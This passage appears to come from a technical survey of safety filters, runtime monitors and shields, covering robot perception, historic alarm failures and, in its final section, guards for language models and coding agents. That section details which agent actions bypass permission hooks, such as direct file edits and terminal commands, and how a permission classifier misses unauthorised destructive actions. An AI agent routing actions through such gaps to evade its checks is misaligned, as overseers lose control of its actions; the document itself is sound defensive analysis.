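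*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026), a follow-up study, reports less favourable results for the conformal shield from 200 simulated runs of 20 steps at each setting. At the setting with the fewest failures, the shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and completed the remaining 2%. At the setting with the most completions, it completed 25% and failed in about three quarters. The perception data for this task were noisy, so these figures are weak evidence about how the shield would perform with a good detector. But they show that a shield can achieve a low failure rate largely by stopping.

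Scarbro and Mangal attribute the high stuck rate to two kinds of information that the conformal shield doesn't use. It treats a state with a 49% probability the same as one that barely made it into the set, and it uses only the current image. Their own shields keep a running estimate of the aircraft's state, based on the whole sequence of images and actions. The simplest one completed 38% of runs at its best setting.

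The most cautious version also allows for uncertainty about the network's error rates. It uses labelled data to derive, for each true state, a range of plausible rates for every answer the network might give. It allows an action only if the action is likely enough to be acceptable under the worst estimate of the aircraft's state that those ranges permit. At its lowest-failure setting in the same comparison, this version failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%. It takes far more computing time than the simple version and was impractical on two of the four tasks tested.

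A conformal guarantee can also be nearly useless for a rare hazard, because it is an average over all images. The corridor is empty at 199 of 200 crossings, so a detector that always returns the set {empty} includes the correct answer 99.5% of the time and meets a 95% target without ever reporting a person. A safety filter depends on how often the set includes a person when one is there. To get a guarantee for that rate, the builder has to calibrate separately on crossings where somebody is present.

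### From one step to a whole run

If the set contains the true state with probability 0.95 at each step, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that it does so at every step of a 20-step run is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Over 100 steps, the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To reach 95% over all 100 steps, the builder would need about 99.95% at each step. With *n* calibration examples, conformal prediction supports a level of at most *n*/(*n* + 1) unless it returns every possible state, so the builder would need at least about 1,950 examples.

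Independence is a strong assumption. Fog can spoil a hundred images in one run and none in the next. When errors cluster like this, more runs are free of errors than the calculation suggests. But without an assumption about how errors cluster, the builder can only add up the risks, and 100 × 5% exceeds 100%, so the sum gives no guarantee.

An error at one step also doesn't have to end in a failure. When Scarbro and Mangal required each action to be acceptable with probability 0.95, their formal lower bound on the chance of avoiding failure over 20 steps was 36%, while 66% of the simulated runs avoided it. The bound was valid but too loose to predict performance. Conversely, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a series of acceptable decisions can add up to an unsafe outcome. For example, a slightly pushy merge may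 avoid a collision but still set off a chain of hard braking behind the car.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues didn't establish even the per-step guarantee for their shield, because a shield changes what the camera sees. They collected the calibration images with the aircraft at random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded aircraft spends more time in some positions than others, so its images aren't exchangeable with the calibration set. They suggest collecting new images from shielded runs, recalibrating and repeating, but leave both this and a whole-run guarantee to future work.

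The method with error-rate ranges avoids this problem because how often the network mistakes "far left" for "centred" doesn't depend on how often the aircraft is far left. The error rates still vary with the weather and the camera, and if rain pushes them outside the measured ranges, this method's guarantee fails too.

Another approach is to calibrate on whole runs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that can spill a bottle. For each recorded run that ended in a spill, the method finds the short sequence of actions that caused it and records the highest spill probability the world model predicted for that sequence. It then sets the shield's threshold so that the chance of accepting a spill-causing sequence is at most a chosen level, provided new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones. Because the calibration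 uses only spills, harmless runs can't make the shield look more reliable than it is. However, the method needs records of accidents. Spills are easy to collect, but accidents involving pedestrians would have to come from a simulator, since causing real ones would be unacceptable.

### Matching speed to the view

Prediction sets describe only what appears in the camera's images, so they leave out a person hidden behind a parked van. Even a perfect detector would miss that person. A cautious driver allows for this by driving slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of road.

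The highest speed that allows this follows from the stopping distance. A car travelling at speed *v* covers *vt* during its delay *t* and then *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. Setting the total equal to the visible distance *d* gives

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = *d*

and solving for *v* gives

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*)

With 20 metres of view, braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the maximum speed that allows a stop within view is −3 + √(9 + 240) ≈ 12.8 m/s, or about 46 km/h.

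That speed is low enough only for a stationary obstacle. A cyclist could be riding towards the car at 5 m/s from just beyond the visible stretch, and would cover 5(*t* + *v*/*a*) metres before the car stopped. Including this distance lowers the limit to about 31 km/h.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) turns this reasoning into a general method. It treats unseen space as possibly containing obstacles whose positions and speeds are unknown but within stated limits. The planner predicts all the places such obstacles could reach and keeps the car out of them. This is an open-world rule because an area stays "possibly occupied" until a sensor shows it to be clear.

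*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) notes that avoiding every place a hidden object could reach often makes driving overly conservative, and that one earlier approach assumed something might emerge at top speed at any moment. One remedy is to use earlier observations. If the car saw an empty side street two seconds ago, anything there now can have travelled no further into it than a vehicle could drive in two seconds.

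Real collisions show the problem is worth this effort. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three that involved Waymo robotaxis between October 2023 and April 2024. A city bus hid the other road user in one collision, a delivery truck in another and an SUV in the third. The injuries were minor, and the collision reports don't assign blame.

Nyberg and colleagues compared three planners in a simulation of a blind crest, where the car's view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car's target speed is 54 km/h, and it can brake at 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay. By the formula above, it has to slow to about 41 km/h to stop within 15 metres.

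- The planner that considered only visible traffic kept its speed and couldn't stop for a stationary car behind the crest.
- The same planner with a safety filter for hidden traffic did stop in time. But the filter braked hard at the crest whether or not a car was there, and when the road was clear the car then accelerated until the filter intervened again.
- A planner that took hidden traffic into account from the start slowed down smoothly beforehand, so the filter never had to intervene.

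The comparison covers one simple single-lane scenario, but the pattern is plausible elsewhere. A filter can keep the vehicle safe, but a comfortable ride requires a planner that accounts for the filter's limits in advance.

*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) describes a filter for a blind crossing that resembles the corridor robot's side passage. The filter starts from the areas where an undetected obstacle could be and expands them at the obstacle's top speed. It then simulates a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as braking, and requires the robot to stay outside the growing areas throughout and to end in a state that remains safe. The filter picks the command closest to the original that keeps such a manoeuvre available. If a person can walk at up to 2 m/s and the manoeuvre takes three seconds, each area grows by six metres, plus a margin for the sizes of the person and the robot.

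They prove that the filter always has an acceptable command and avoids every hidden obstacle that moves within the predicted areas, as long as the robot starts from a recoverable state and each new prediction passes a fresh check. In randomised tests, the filter succeeded more often than five other methods at every obstacle density, and each decision took milliseconds. They also tested it on a real robot.

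The proof doesn't cover someone running if the builder assumed people walk. Nyberg and colleagues also assume that hidden drivers obey traffic rules, and in their crest scenario nothing comes towards the car, so a driver on the wrong side of the road would break the guarantee. A larger allowance covers more of these cases but slows the machine further.

Nyberg and colleagues assume perfect perception within the field of view, so their planner is open-world only about areas it can't see, such as the road behind the bus. It is closed-world about the visible road, where it treats a pedestrian the detector misses as absent. They suggest shrinking the assumed field of view by a small margin, which would help with objects near its edge but not with a missed person in the centre.

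### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

A network can also make bad predictions when nothing blocks the view, if the situation is unlike its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how this causes errors in a filter that relies on a world model. In the paper's example, a toy car must avoid two regions, but the training data contain no runs that enter one of them. When the model simulates driving into that region, it predicts an impossible jump to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter approves the action.

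UNISafe uses several small networks that each predict the world model's internal state after an action. The networks have learned from the same examples, so their predictions agree in familiar situations but tend to differ in unfamiliar ones. If the disagreement exceeds a cut-off, the filter counts the predicted state as a failure, like a collapsed tower or a collision. It also works backwards from these failure states so that it can steer away from them while a safe alternative still exists.

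The disagreement measure tries to exclude ordinary randomness. A tumbling block is hard to predict however much data the networks have, and counting such noise as danger makes the filter too cautious. The team tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
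|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as well | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter that considered only known failures, and succeeded slightly more often. But it intervened in about 38% of cases, compared with 7% for the other filter. The last row shows that the gains disappear when the filter treats every kind of uncertainty as a hazard. On a real robot arm, the team replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked over a Jenga tower, and UNISafe again failed less often than the filter for known failures.

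The filter's performance depends heavily on the choice of cut-off. In a test with the toy car, where the training data contained no failures, the filter identified 95% of the unsafe states with one cut-off but only 43% with a slightly looser one.

Seo and colleagues set the cut-off by conformal prediction. They had no labelled examples of unfamiliar situations, so they calibrated on familiar ones. This guarantees that familiar situations will rarely exceed the cut-off, which limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee how many unfamiliar situations the filter will flag. They acknowledge this and other limits: the world model can be wrong in familiar situations too, the small networks may not reflect its real uncertainty, and the method assumes that no unexpected disturbance or visual distraction occurs during operation.

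### Hazards the model cannot represent

Every design in this section has a list of things that can be true, and it can miss a hazard outside that list. The taxiing aircraft has 15 states, each a combination of position and heading. If a fuel truck is parked on the centre line, the prediction set can contain the aircraft's true position every time without including anything about the truck. The shield allows "straight" because it is acceptable in all the listed states. More calibration images won't change this, because the conformal guarantee covers only the 15 states and already holds for them. Ma and colleagues make the general point that better calibration cannot recover a hazard the model cannot represent.

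Disagreement between networks is a partial remedy because it can flag a scene without identifying what is wrong with it. However, the networks in UNISafe work from the world model's compressed version of the scene. If the compression gives a closed glass door and an open doorway the same internal state, the networks receive the same input for both and will all predict that the way is clear.

Ma and colleagues propose that a world model should expose the limits of what it covers, and that a separate safety mechanism should check whether the current situation falls within those limits. If not, the machine could gather more information, wait or give up the action. They report no test results and leave the hardest part unsolved, which is finding a signal for the check that differs when the unknown hazard is present.

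For hazards that a team can think of, it can look for that signal in advance. The corridor robot's team might draw up this table:

| Hazard | Unlabelled range sensor | Set of possible states | Unseen or unfamiliar counts as danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in view whom the camera misses | Stops, unless it misses them too | Stops if "person" stays in the set | Little help if the image looks ordinary |
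| Person in the side passage | No help | No help | Slows before the opening |
| Open floor hatch | Stops only if it measures the floor | No help without a state for it | Stops only if the networks disagree |
| Closed glass door | Depends on the sensor, since laser light can pass through glass | No help without a state for it | No help if it looks like an open doorway |
| Spilled oil | Probably no help | No help without a state for it | Stops only if the networks disagree |

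Detecting the glass door requires another kind of sensor, such as ultrasound, which reflects off glass. The oil has no dependable entry in any column, so it stays among the hazards that the team has accepted as a default. The robot must therefore move slowly enough that a skid would do little harm.

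## Keeping a permission valid over time and noticing a dead monitor

A correct report that a corridor is empty can go out of date while the robot is crossing it. The *Physical AI* survey notes that a target can likewise become outdated while a robot is still computing how to reach it.

The filter therefore has to keep checking, usually through a monitor that runs while the robot operates. But if the monitor reports only hazards, a lack of reports can mean either that the corridor is clear or that the monitor has crashed.

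### Satisfied, violated or not yet decided

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks a running system against a written rule. The rule often concerns order or timing, such as "the robot must not enter the corridor until its self-test has passed". The monitor has only ever seen the beginning of the run, so it may be too early to judge. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore defined three verdicts. If *u* is the record so far and *σ* is any possible continuation, the verdict is:

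- satisfied, if *u* followed by *σ* obeys the rule for every *σ*
- violated, if *u* followed by *σ* breaks the rule for every *σ*
- inconclusive, if some continuations obey the rule and others break it.

The verdict on the self-test rule starts as inconclusive. If the self-test passes before the robot enters, the rule is permanently satisfied, whatever the robot does next. If the robot enters first, the rule is permanently violated.

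Bauer and colleagues build each monitor from two automata, simple machines that change state as events arrive. One tracks whether the run can still obey the rule, and the other tracks whether it can still break it. The monitor gives its verdict at the first event that leaves only one outcome possible. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, but their implementation avoids part of this growth by computing states only as the run reaches them. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends the three verdicts to systems whose parts run at the same time.

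Many safety rules can never reach "satisfied". The robot could break the rule "never move while a person is in the way" at any time, so no finite run proves that it will always obey. A healthy monitor will report "inconclusive" for as long as the robot obeys the rule, and a filter that blocked every inconclusive case would never let it move. The filter can instead add the proposed action to the record and block the action if the resulting record would violate the rule.

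A monitor can never reach a verdict on some rules. It can't find "Every call for help eventually gets an answer" violated, because an answer could still come, or satisfied, because a later call could go unanswered. Bauer and colleagues call a record "ugly" if no verdict can ever follow it. A monitor for this rule would run normally and never report anything. A 30-second deadline solves this, because a call still unanswered after 30 seconds violates the rule.

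### A log with one missing sample

"Inconclusive" covers uncertainty about the future, but the definition assumes that the monitor has a complete record up to now. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, point out that this assumption fails when messages arrive late or get lost. Their monitors record any period without information as a gap, treat its contents as unknown, and combine the truth values with Kleene's tables.

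Suppose the corridor robot may enter only if the last three camera samples, taken one second apart, all showed an empty corridor. The sample for second 3 is lost. The table compares a monitor that only checks for reports of a person with one that tracks missing samples.

| Second | Camera sample | Monitor that looks only for reports | Monitor that tracks gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty | Clear | Unknown |
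| 1 | Empty | Clear | Unknown |
| 2 | Empty | Clear | Clear |
| 3 | Missing | Clear | Unknown |
| 4 | Empty | Clear | Unknown |
| 5 | Empty | Clear | Unknown |
| 6 | Empty | Clear | Clear |

One lost sample leaves the robot without permission for three seconds. The permission is also unknown for the first two seconds after the monitor starts, because the monitor has no history. Restarting a crashed monitor therefore doesn't immediately restore the permission.

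If the missing sample arrives at second 4 and shows an empty corridor, the monitor that tracks gaps can immediately change its verdict from "unknown" to "clear". If the sample shows a person, the verdict becomes "not clear" until second 6. The monitor doesn't have to reverse a definite verdict in either case, and Basin and colleagues prove that this holds for their method in general. If the sample shows a person, the simpler monitor would have to withdraw the "clear" it gave at second 3, and the robot might already be in the corridor by then.

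To close a gap, a monitor needs evidence that nothing happened during it. The camera provides this by sending a sample every second, even when no one is there. For irregular events such as bank transactions, Basin and colleagues suggest numbering the messages. Receiving messages 41 and 42 then shows that no transaction took place between them.

A monitor could also wait to process messages until it has them all in order, but this can delay reporting a violation that it already has enough messages to prove. The prototype by Basin and colleagues handles messages in any order, at hundreds to thousands of events per second depending on the rule. However, it relies on accurate time stamps. If the camera's clock runs two seconds fast, an old picture will look fresh and the verdict will be wrong.

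*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes monitors that can give additional verdicts. One such verdict is that a rule's status is unknown but the monitor will never detect a violation. A filter could use this verdict to stop waiting for the monitor to detect one.

### Alarms that stopped without notice

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. According to the final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. It had stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up. The operators relied on the software to alert them to faults and did not know it had failed.

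Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed without setting off an alarm. A neighbouring utility had phoned about a separate, brief fault, and when it called again to confirm the fault, FirstEnergy's operator answered that there had been no alarms and so no sign of a problem. The operator dismissed a report based on working equipment because a failed alarm system had been silent. The operators did not discuss the alarm failure with the company's computer staff until 3:42 p.m., almost 90 minutes after the last alarm. The computer staff had restarted a failed server by then, but they had not asked the operators whether alarms were arriving.

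Air France flight 447 lost a warning in a different way. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report of the BEA (2012), the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

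The stall warning used vanes that measure the angle of the oncoming air. When measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the vanes' readings as invalid and switched the warning off, because vanes are unreliable without enough airflow and could set off false warnings. But this meant the warning was silent both when the data was invalid and when there was no stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which is the right response to a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The crew could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake. They also hadn't recovered while the warning was sounding, so its silence can't explain the accident by itself. The BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds.

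Ordinary software can fail in the same way. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block*, a programmer's first-person account from 2026, describes a check meant to keep passwords and confidential text out of shared code. The helper program that supplied the forbidden patterns crashed because a software library was missing. The check read the helper's empty output as an empty list of patterns, searched for nothing and approved the change. An error message appeared, but nobody saw it in time. The repaired check requires the helper to exit without an error, end its output with a marker and supply at least one pattern.

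### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a message that a monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the messages stop, the filter treats the monitor as dead.

A heartbeat has to come from the part that can fail. FirstEnergy's main alarm server kept running for almost half an hour after the alarm software stalled, so a heartbeat from the server would have continued during that time. It would have been better to create a harmless test alarm every minute and check that it reached the operators' screens. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* recommends a similar test, in which the builder feeds the check a harmless marker that it should catch. It also separates missing, stale, failed and healthy results, because each calls for a different diagnosis.

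A heartbeat would not have helped on flight 447, where the warning software was running and following its rules. It also doesn't help when a camera monitor runs normally but fails to recognise glare.

### Permissions that expire

A heartbeat signal only helps if something responds when it stops. With expiring permissions, that response is automatic, because the filter grants each permission for a short time and the robot stops unless a new one arrives. A crashed camera, a crashed filter or a broken radio link will therefore stop the robot.

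The corridor robot travels at 1.5 m/s. If a permission lasts 3 seconds after the last good check, the robot covers 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 metres before it lapses. If the robot then takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s², it travels another 0.3 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, for a total of 5.55 metres. This takes 4.2 seconds, in which a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 6.3 metres. The permission is therefore safe only if the last check showed almost 12 metres of clear floor ahead.

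If a permission lasts *T* seconds, the robot and the person together cover 3*T* + 2.85 metres. If the camera can see only 5 metres, *T* can be at most about 0.7 seconds. The clock has to start when the camera takes the picture. If it starts when the permission arrives, and processing takes half a second, the robot can travel another 0.75 metres on old evidence.

Short permissions also cause more needless stops. Suppose the filter renews the permission four times a second and 1% of renewals are lost at random. A 0.7-second permission lasts through one lost renewal but lapses after two in a row, which would happen about 1.4 times per hour of driving. A 0.4-second permission lapses after a single lost renewal, which would happen about 140 times an hour. Losses will probably cluster where the radio signal is weak, so the robot would tend to stop in the same few places.

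### Track circuits and the Fort Totten collision

Railways have long used designs in which the loss of a signal stops trains. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes how Washington's Metrorail detected trains at the time. The track was divided into electrically separate blocks, and equipment sent a coded signal through the rails from one end of each block to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrived, it energised a relay, an electrically operated switch, and the block counted as vacant. A train's wheels and axles connected the two rails and diverted the signal, so the relay lost power and the block counted as occupied.

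A cut cable or a dead transmitter also makes the relay drop, so these failures stop traffic instead of hiding a train. The hardware implements strong negation, because "no train" requires a positive signal. The design causes some false alarms. Metrorail's computer recorded about 5,000 alarms a week for empty blocks that appeared occupied, and about 100 of the roughly 3,000 blocks produced most of them.

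Metrorail trains also used a form of expiring permission. The system sent speed commands to each train through the rails, and a train that received none defaulted to 0 mph and stopped.

Despite both protections, a train ran into the back of a standing train near Fort Totten station on 22 June 2009. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and ambulances took 52 others to hospital.

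Five days earlier, workers had replaced a component of the track circuit at the site, and technicians had raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. At that setting, the transmitter's amplifier produced stray pulses that leaked through the equipment racks to the receiver without passing through the rails. The pulses resembled the coded signal closely enough to energise the relay, so the block counted as vacant even with a train in it. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure. In later tests the fault disappeared at 30% and at 60%, so a technician testing at either setting could have missed it.

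For those five days, the system failed to detect almost every train in the block. Those trains also lost their speed commands, because the system sent commands only to trains in blocks it registered as occupied. Most apparently had enough momentum to roll through. But one train, moving slowly behind another, stopped inside the block. The train behind it had received a 0 mph command and stopped too. After 39 seconds its command changed to 55 mph and stayed there until the collision, less than a minute later. The expiring permission had stopped the train that lost its commands but couldn't stop the one behind it, because the system kept renewing the second train's permission based on a false "vacant" reading.

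Data about earlier train movements could have exposed the fault. The speed calculation used only the current state of each block, so it ignored whether a train had entered a block and never come out. The control centre's computer did follow trains from block to block, and it raised an alarm when a block appeared to miss one. But there were about 3,000 of these alarms a week, and the computer cleared each one after a minute if nobody responded. If every trace of a train vanished for 30 seconds, the computer removed the train from the display without an alarm. Metrorail had a reason for this too, since faulty circuits made more than 1,000 nonexistent trains appear each week.

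A correct test would also have shown that the block was failing to detect trains, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to Metrorail's general manager. After two near-collisions in 2005, Metrorail's engineers learned that a faulty circuit could detect a simulated train at either end of a block and miss one in the middle. They issued an instruction to test the middle as well, but none of the technicians whom NTSB investigators interviewed knew about it.

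The energised relay protects against faults that remove the signal, which would otherwise hide trains. The fault at Fort Totten created a false signal instead, so the accident doesn't show that the relay is a bad design. When Metrorail tested 1,482 circuits in late 2009, it found similar stray pulses in both the transmitter and receiver of 82, and judged the pulses in eight of those strong enough to need correction. The NTSB considered the remaining risk unacceptable and recommended removing all equipment of that type.

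Filter builders should therefore look for anything besides a clear path that could produce the "clear" signal. The corridor robot would have the same problem if its camera software froze and kept sending the last image with new time stamps. The filter could detect this by blinking a small lamp in the camera's view in a random pattern, because an old image would not match the new pattern.

### Restrictions that last until evidence lifts them

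Permissions should expire, but a report of danger should not disappear just because the data behind it has stopped. The stall warning on flight 447 stopped when its data became invalid, and Metrorail's display deleted a train when the data about it stopped. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (October 2026), Tsai, Lyu and colleagues argue that a restriction should stay active until it is lifted by fresh evidence or by someone with the authority to change it. Their position paper, from the University of California, Berkeley, draws on earlier research and thought experiments but reports no new experiments.

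In one thought experiment, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and starts to rinse it, but another task interrupts. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't tell by looking whether any paint is left, and a task record that reads "cleaned" may show only that it tried to clean the cloth. The robot should check the cloth, wash it again or use one it knows is clean.

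The paper proposes storing each restriction with the object it applies to, the evidence for it and the evidence that would lift it. The robot would keep this record when it changes tasks, even if the record is irrelevant to the new task. If a guest asked for something from a room that the owner had made off limits to the robot, the request would not lift the owner's restriction.

This approach works only if the robot can obtain the evidence. Tsai and colleagues note that an existing benchmark with a similar rule about contaminated tools gets the tool's condition from a simulator, which a real kitchen doesn't have. The robot must also distinguish the cloth from others that look like it. If it can't, restrictions will accumulate and it will keep asking for help. The corridor robot would have this problem if it saw someone enter a side passage with another exit and no sensor, because it would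 never get evidence that the person had left. The paper proposes tests that vary the cloth's history while keeping the final scene the same, but until someone runs them, it is unclear how often such a robot would get stuck.

The paper's other main requirement is that the robot always keep a safe way out. Stopping does not always provide one, because an abrupt stop can cause harm. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm stopped in 0.87 seconds and the water tilted only 5.3 degrees.

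The load therefore affects how long a permission can last. Suppose the corridor robot is carrying soup and can brake at only 0.75 m/s², half its usual rate. At 1.5 m/s, it and an approaching person would together cover 5.1 metres before it stopped, even if the permission expired the moment the camera took its picture. The robot can see only 5 metres ahead, so no permission would be short enough. If the robot slows to 1 m/s before it enters, the 0.7-second permission works again.

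## Setting up guards for language models and software agents

Language models also need safety filters, because they answer questions from the public and, as software agents, run commands, edit files and send messages. Developers commonly use text classifiers, which label a message as safe or assign it to a category of harm, and permission systems, which check each action an agent proposes using written rules, a classifier or both. These guards can lack information they need, either because a harm is missing from their list or because the deciding fact is in a file they don't receive.

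### When no category matches

The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open classifiers that check both prompts and responses. The classifiers' policy has nine categories: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political misinformation, copyright and, for prompts only, attempts to override a model's instructions. Because nobody can list everything harmless, the classifiers in practice label text "safe" when it resembles none of the listed harms.

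If a building manager asks an assistant to send the corridor robot down the main exit route during a fire drill, a guard with this policy would probably label the request safe, because it is polite and matches none of the nine categories. This makes the guard poorly suited to deciding what a robot may do, though it isn't a defect in a tool for moderating text.

A category on the list can also have little training data. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) bases its seven categories on an industry standard but merges hazards that have too few public examples for a category of their own. It keeps self-harm separate even though the data for it are sparse.

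Evidence on whether guards recognise harms missing from their training data is mixed. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed some risk topics from a small classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on them. It reports that the classifier still recognised these prompts as unsafe, because it had learned features that unsafe requests share. But the removed topics came from the same dataset as the rest, so the test prompts covered new subjects in a familiar style.

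*ProGuard* (2025) sets the harder task of naming a harm that is missing from the given list. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, tended to assign prompts with unlisted harms to an existing category. A model trained for the task did much better, though its developers still call the task highly challenging. A wrong category does little damage if the guard blocks the message anyway, but it hides from the guard's developers that their list is incomplete.

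*From Refusal to Recovery* proposes defining failure by outcomes instead of by kinds of text. For example, a shopping agent fails if the user's bank balance drops below a month's living costs, whatever the agent bought. In simulated driving and shopping, guards trained on outcomes predicted failures more accurately than guards trained on substitutes such as text labels. A list of outcomes can have gaps too, since a limit on the bank balance would not catch an order for the wrong medicine.

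### What "controversial" and a confidence score express

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. To create it, the team trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair was stricter. When the two models disagreed about a message, the team labelled it controversial. Users can treat these messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

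Whether strict or loose mode works better depends on whose policy the test follows. On a set of prompts from OpenAI, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. F1 falls with both misses and false alarms. On another set, Aegis, the model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

The "controversial" label therefore marks content on which reasonable policies differ, and a builder could send that content to a person for review. It does not mark missing information or unfamiliar subjects. The strict and loose models would probably both classify the fire-drill request as safe, so a builder who treated "controversial" as "unknown" would not catch it.

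Some guards also give a confidence score with each verdict. If a guard is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. F1 does not measure calibration, because a guard can have a high F1 while reporting 99% confidence for both its right and wrong verdicts. The confidence score usually compares only the available labels, so a guard can still label a request "safe" with 99% confidence when the request is unlike anything in its training data.

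A team can check calibration by having people label a sample of logged verdicts and comparing their labels with the guard's reported confidence. When harms are rare, a guard can be well calibrated and still miss all of them by labeling everything safe, so the sample needs enough harmful requests to measure how many the guard misses.

### Missing verdicts and unchecked actions

A guard built on a language model writes its verdict as text, and another program has to extract it. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, extracts Qwen3Guard's verdicts by pattern matching. If a program blocks a message only when it finds the word "unsafe", an empty, cut-off or oddly worded reply lets the message through. The same happens if the guard takes too long and the program carries on without it. The program should require a complete reply with exactly one valid label, and allow the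 message only if that label is "safe".

Unreadable replies can be common. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) asked models logic questions with a fixed answer format. They could not extract an answer from 84 of 640 replies by one open model, DeepSeek-R1 32B. Guards trained to produce a label probably do better, but a builder can easily check by counting the failures.

Permission systems can also miss an action. They usually rely on hooks, points where the agent's program calls outside code before it acts. An action without a hook runs unchecked. HOL, which makes a guard for coding agents, publishes a list of such gaps. The guard receives nothing when the model in OpenAI's Codex edits a file directly instead of through a tool call. In the code editor Cursor, commands in the built-in terminal bypass the guard unless the terminal runs inside an agent session. HOL also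 lists its connections to Kimi Code, Grok Build and ZCode as fail-open.

HOL adds that a gap doesn't make an agent unsafe, since another control may cover it. Buyers should ask any supplier for a similar list, because the guard's own log can't show actions that never reached it.

### Anthropic's permission classifier for Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve its commands and file edits. Users approved 93% of the requests, and many stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative that sorts actions into three groups:

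1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check. So do actions that match a narrow rule written by the user.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because users can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model that allows or blocks it.

The model works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that answer is to block, it considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

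| Test | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's authorisation missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, cutting the rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but lets more dangerous actions through. In a session of 200 actions, the user could expect 17 needless blocks at the higher rate. At the lower rate, there is a 55% chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

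In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The classifier's instructions already treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, which is a form of default deny, but the classifier accepted weak evidence of consent.

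*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests in 128 scenarios. These covered four tasks, including deleting old branches and cancelling jobs. According to BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones.

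Anthropic's 17% comes from real sessions, while these requests were meant to be hard, so the two results don't contradict each other. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier. The paper attributes this to file edits in particular, which run unchecked inside the project. An agent that can't delete a record by command may be able to do so by editing a file. The classifier still missed 70% of the actions that did reach it.

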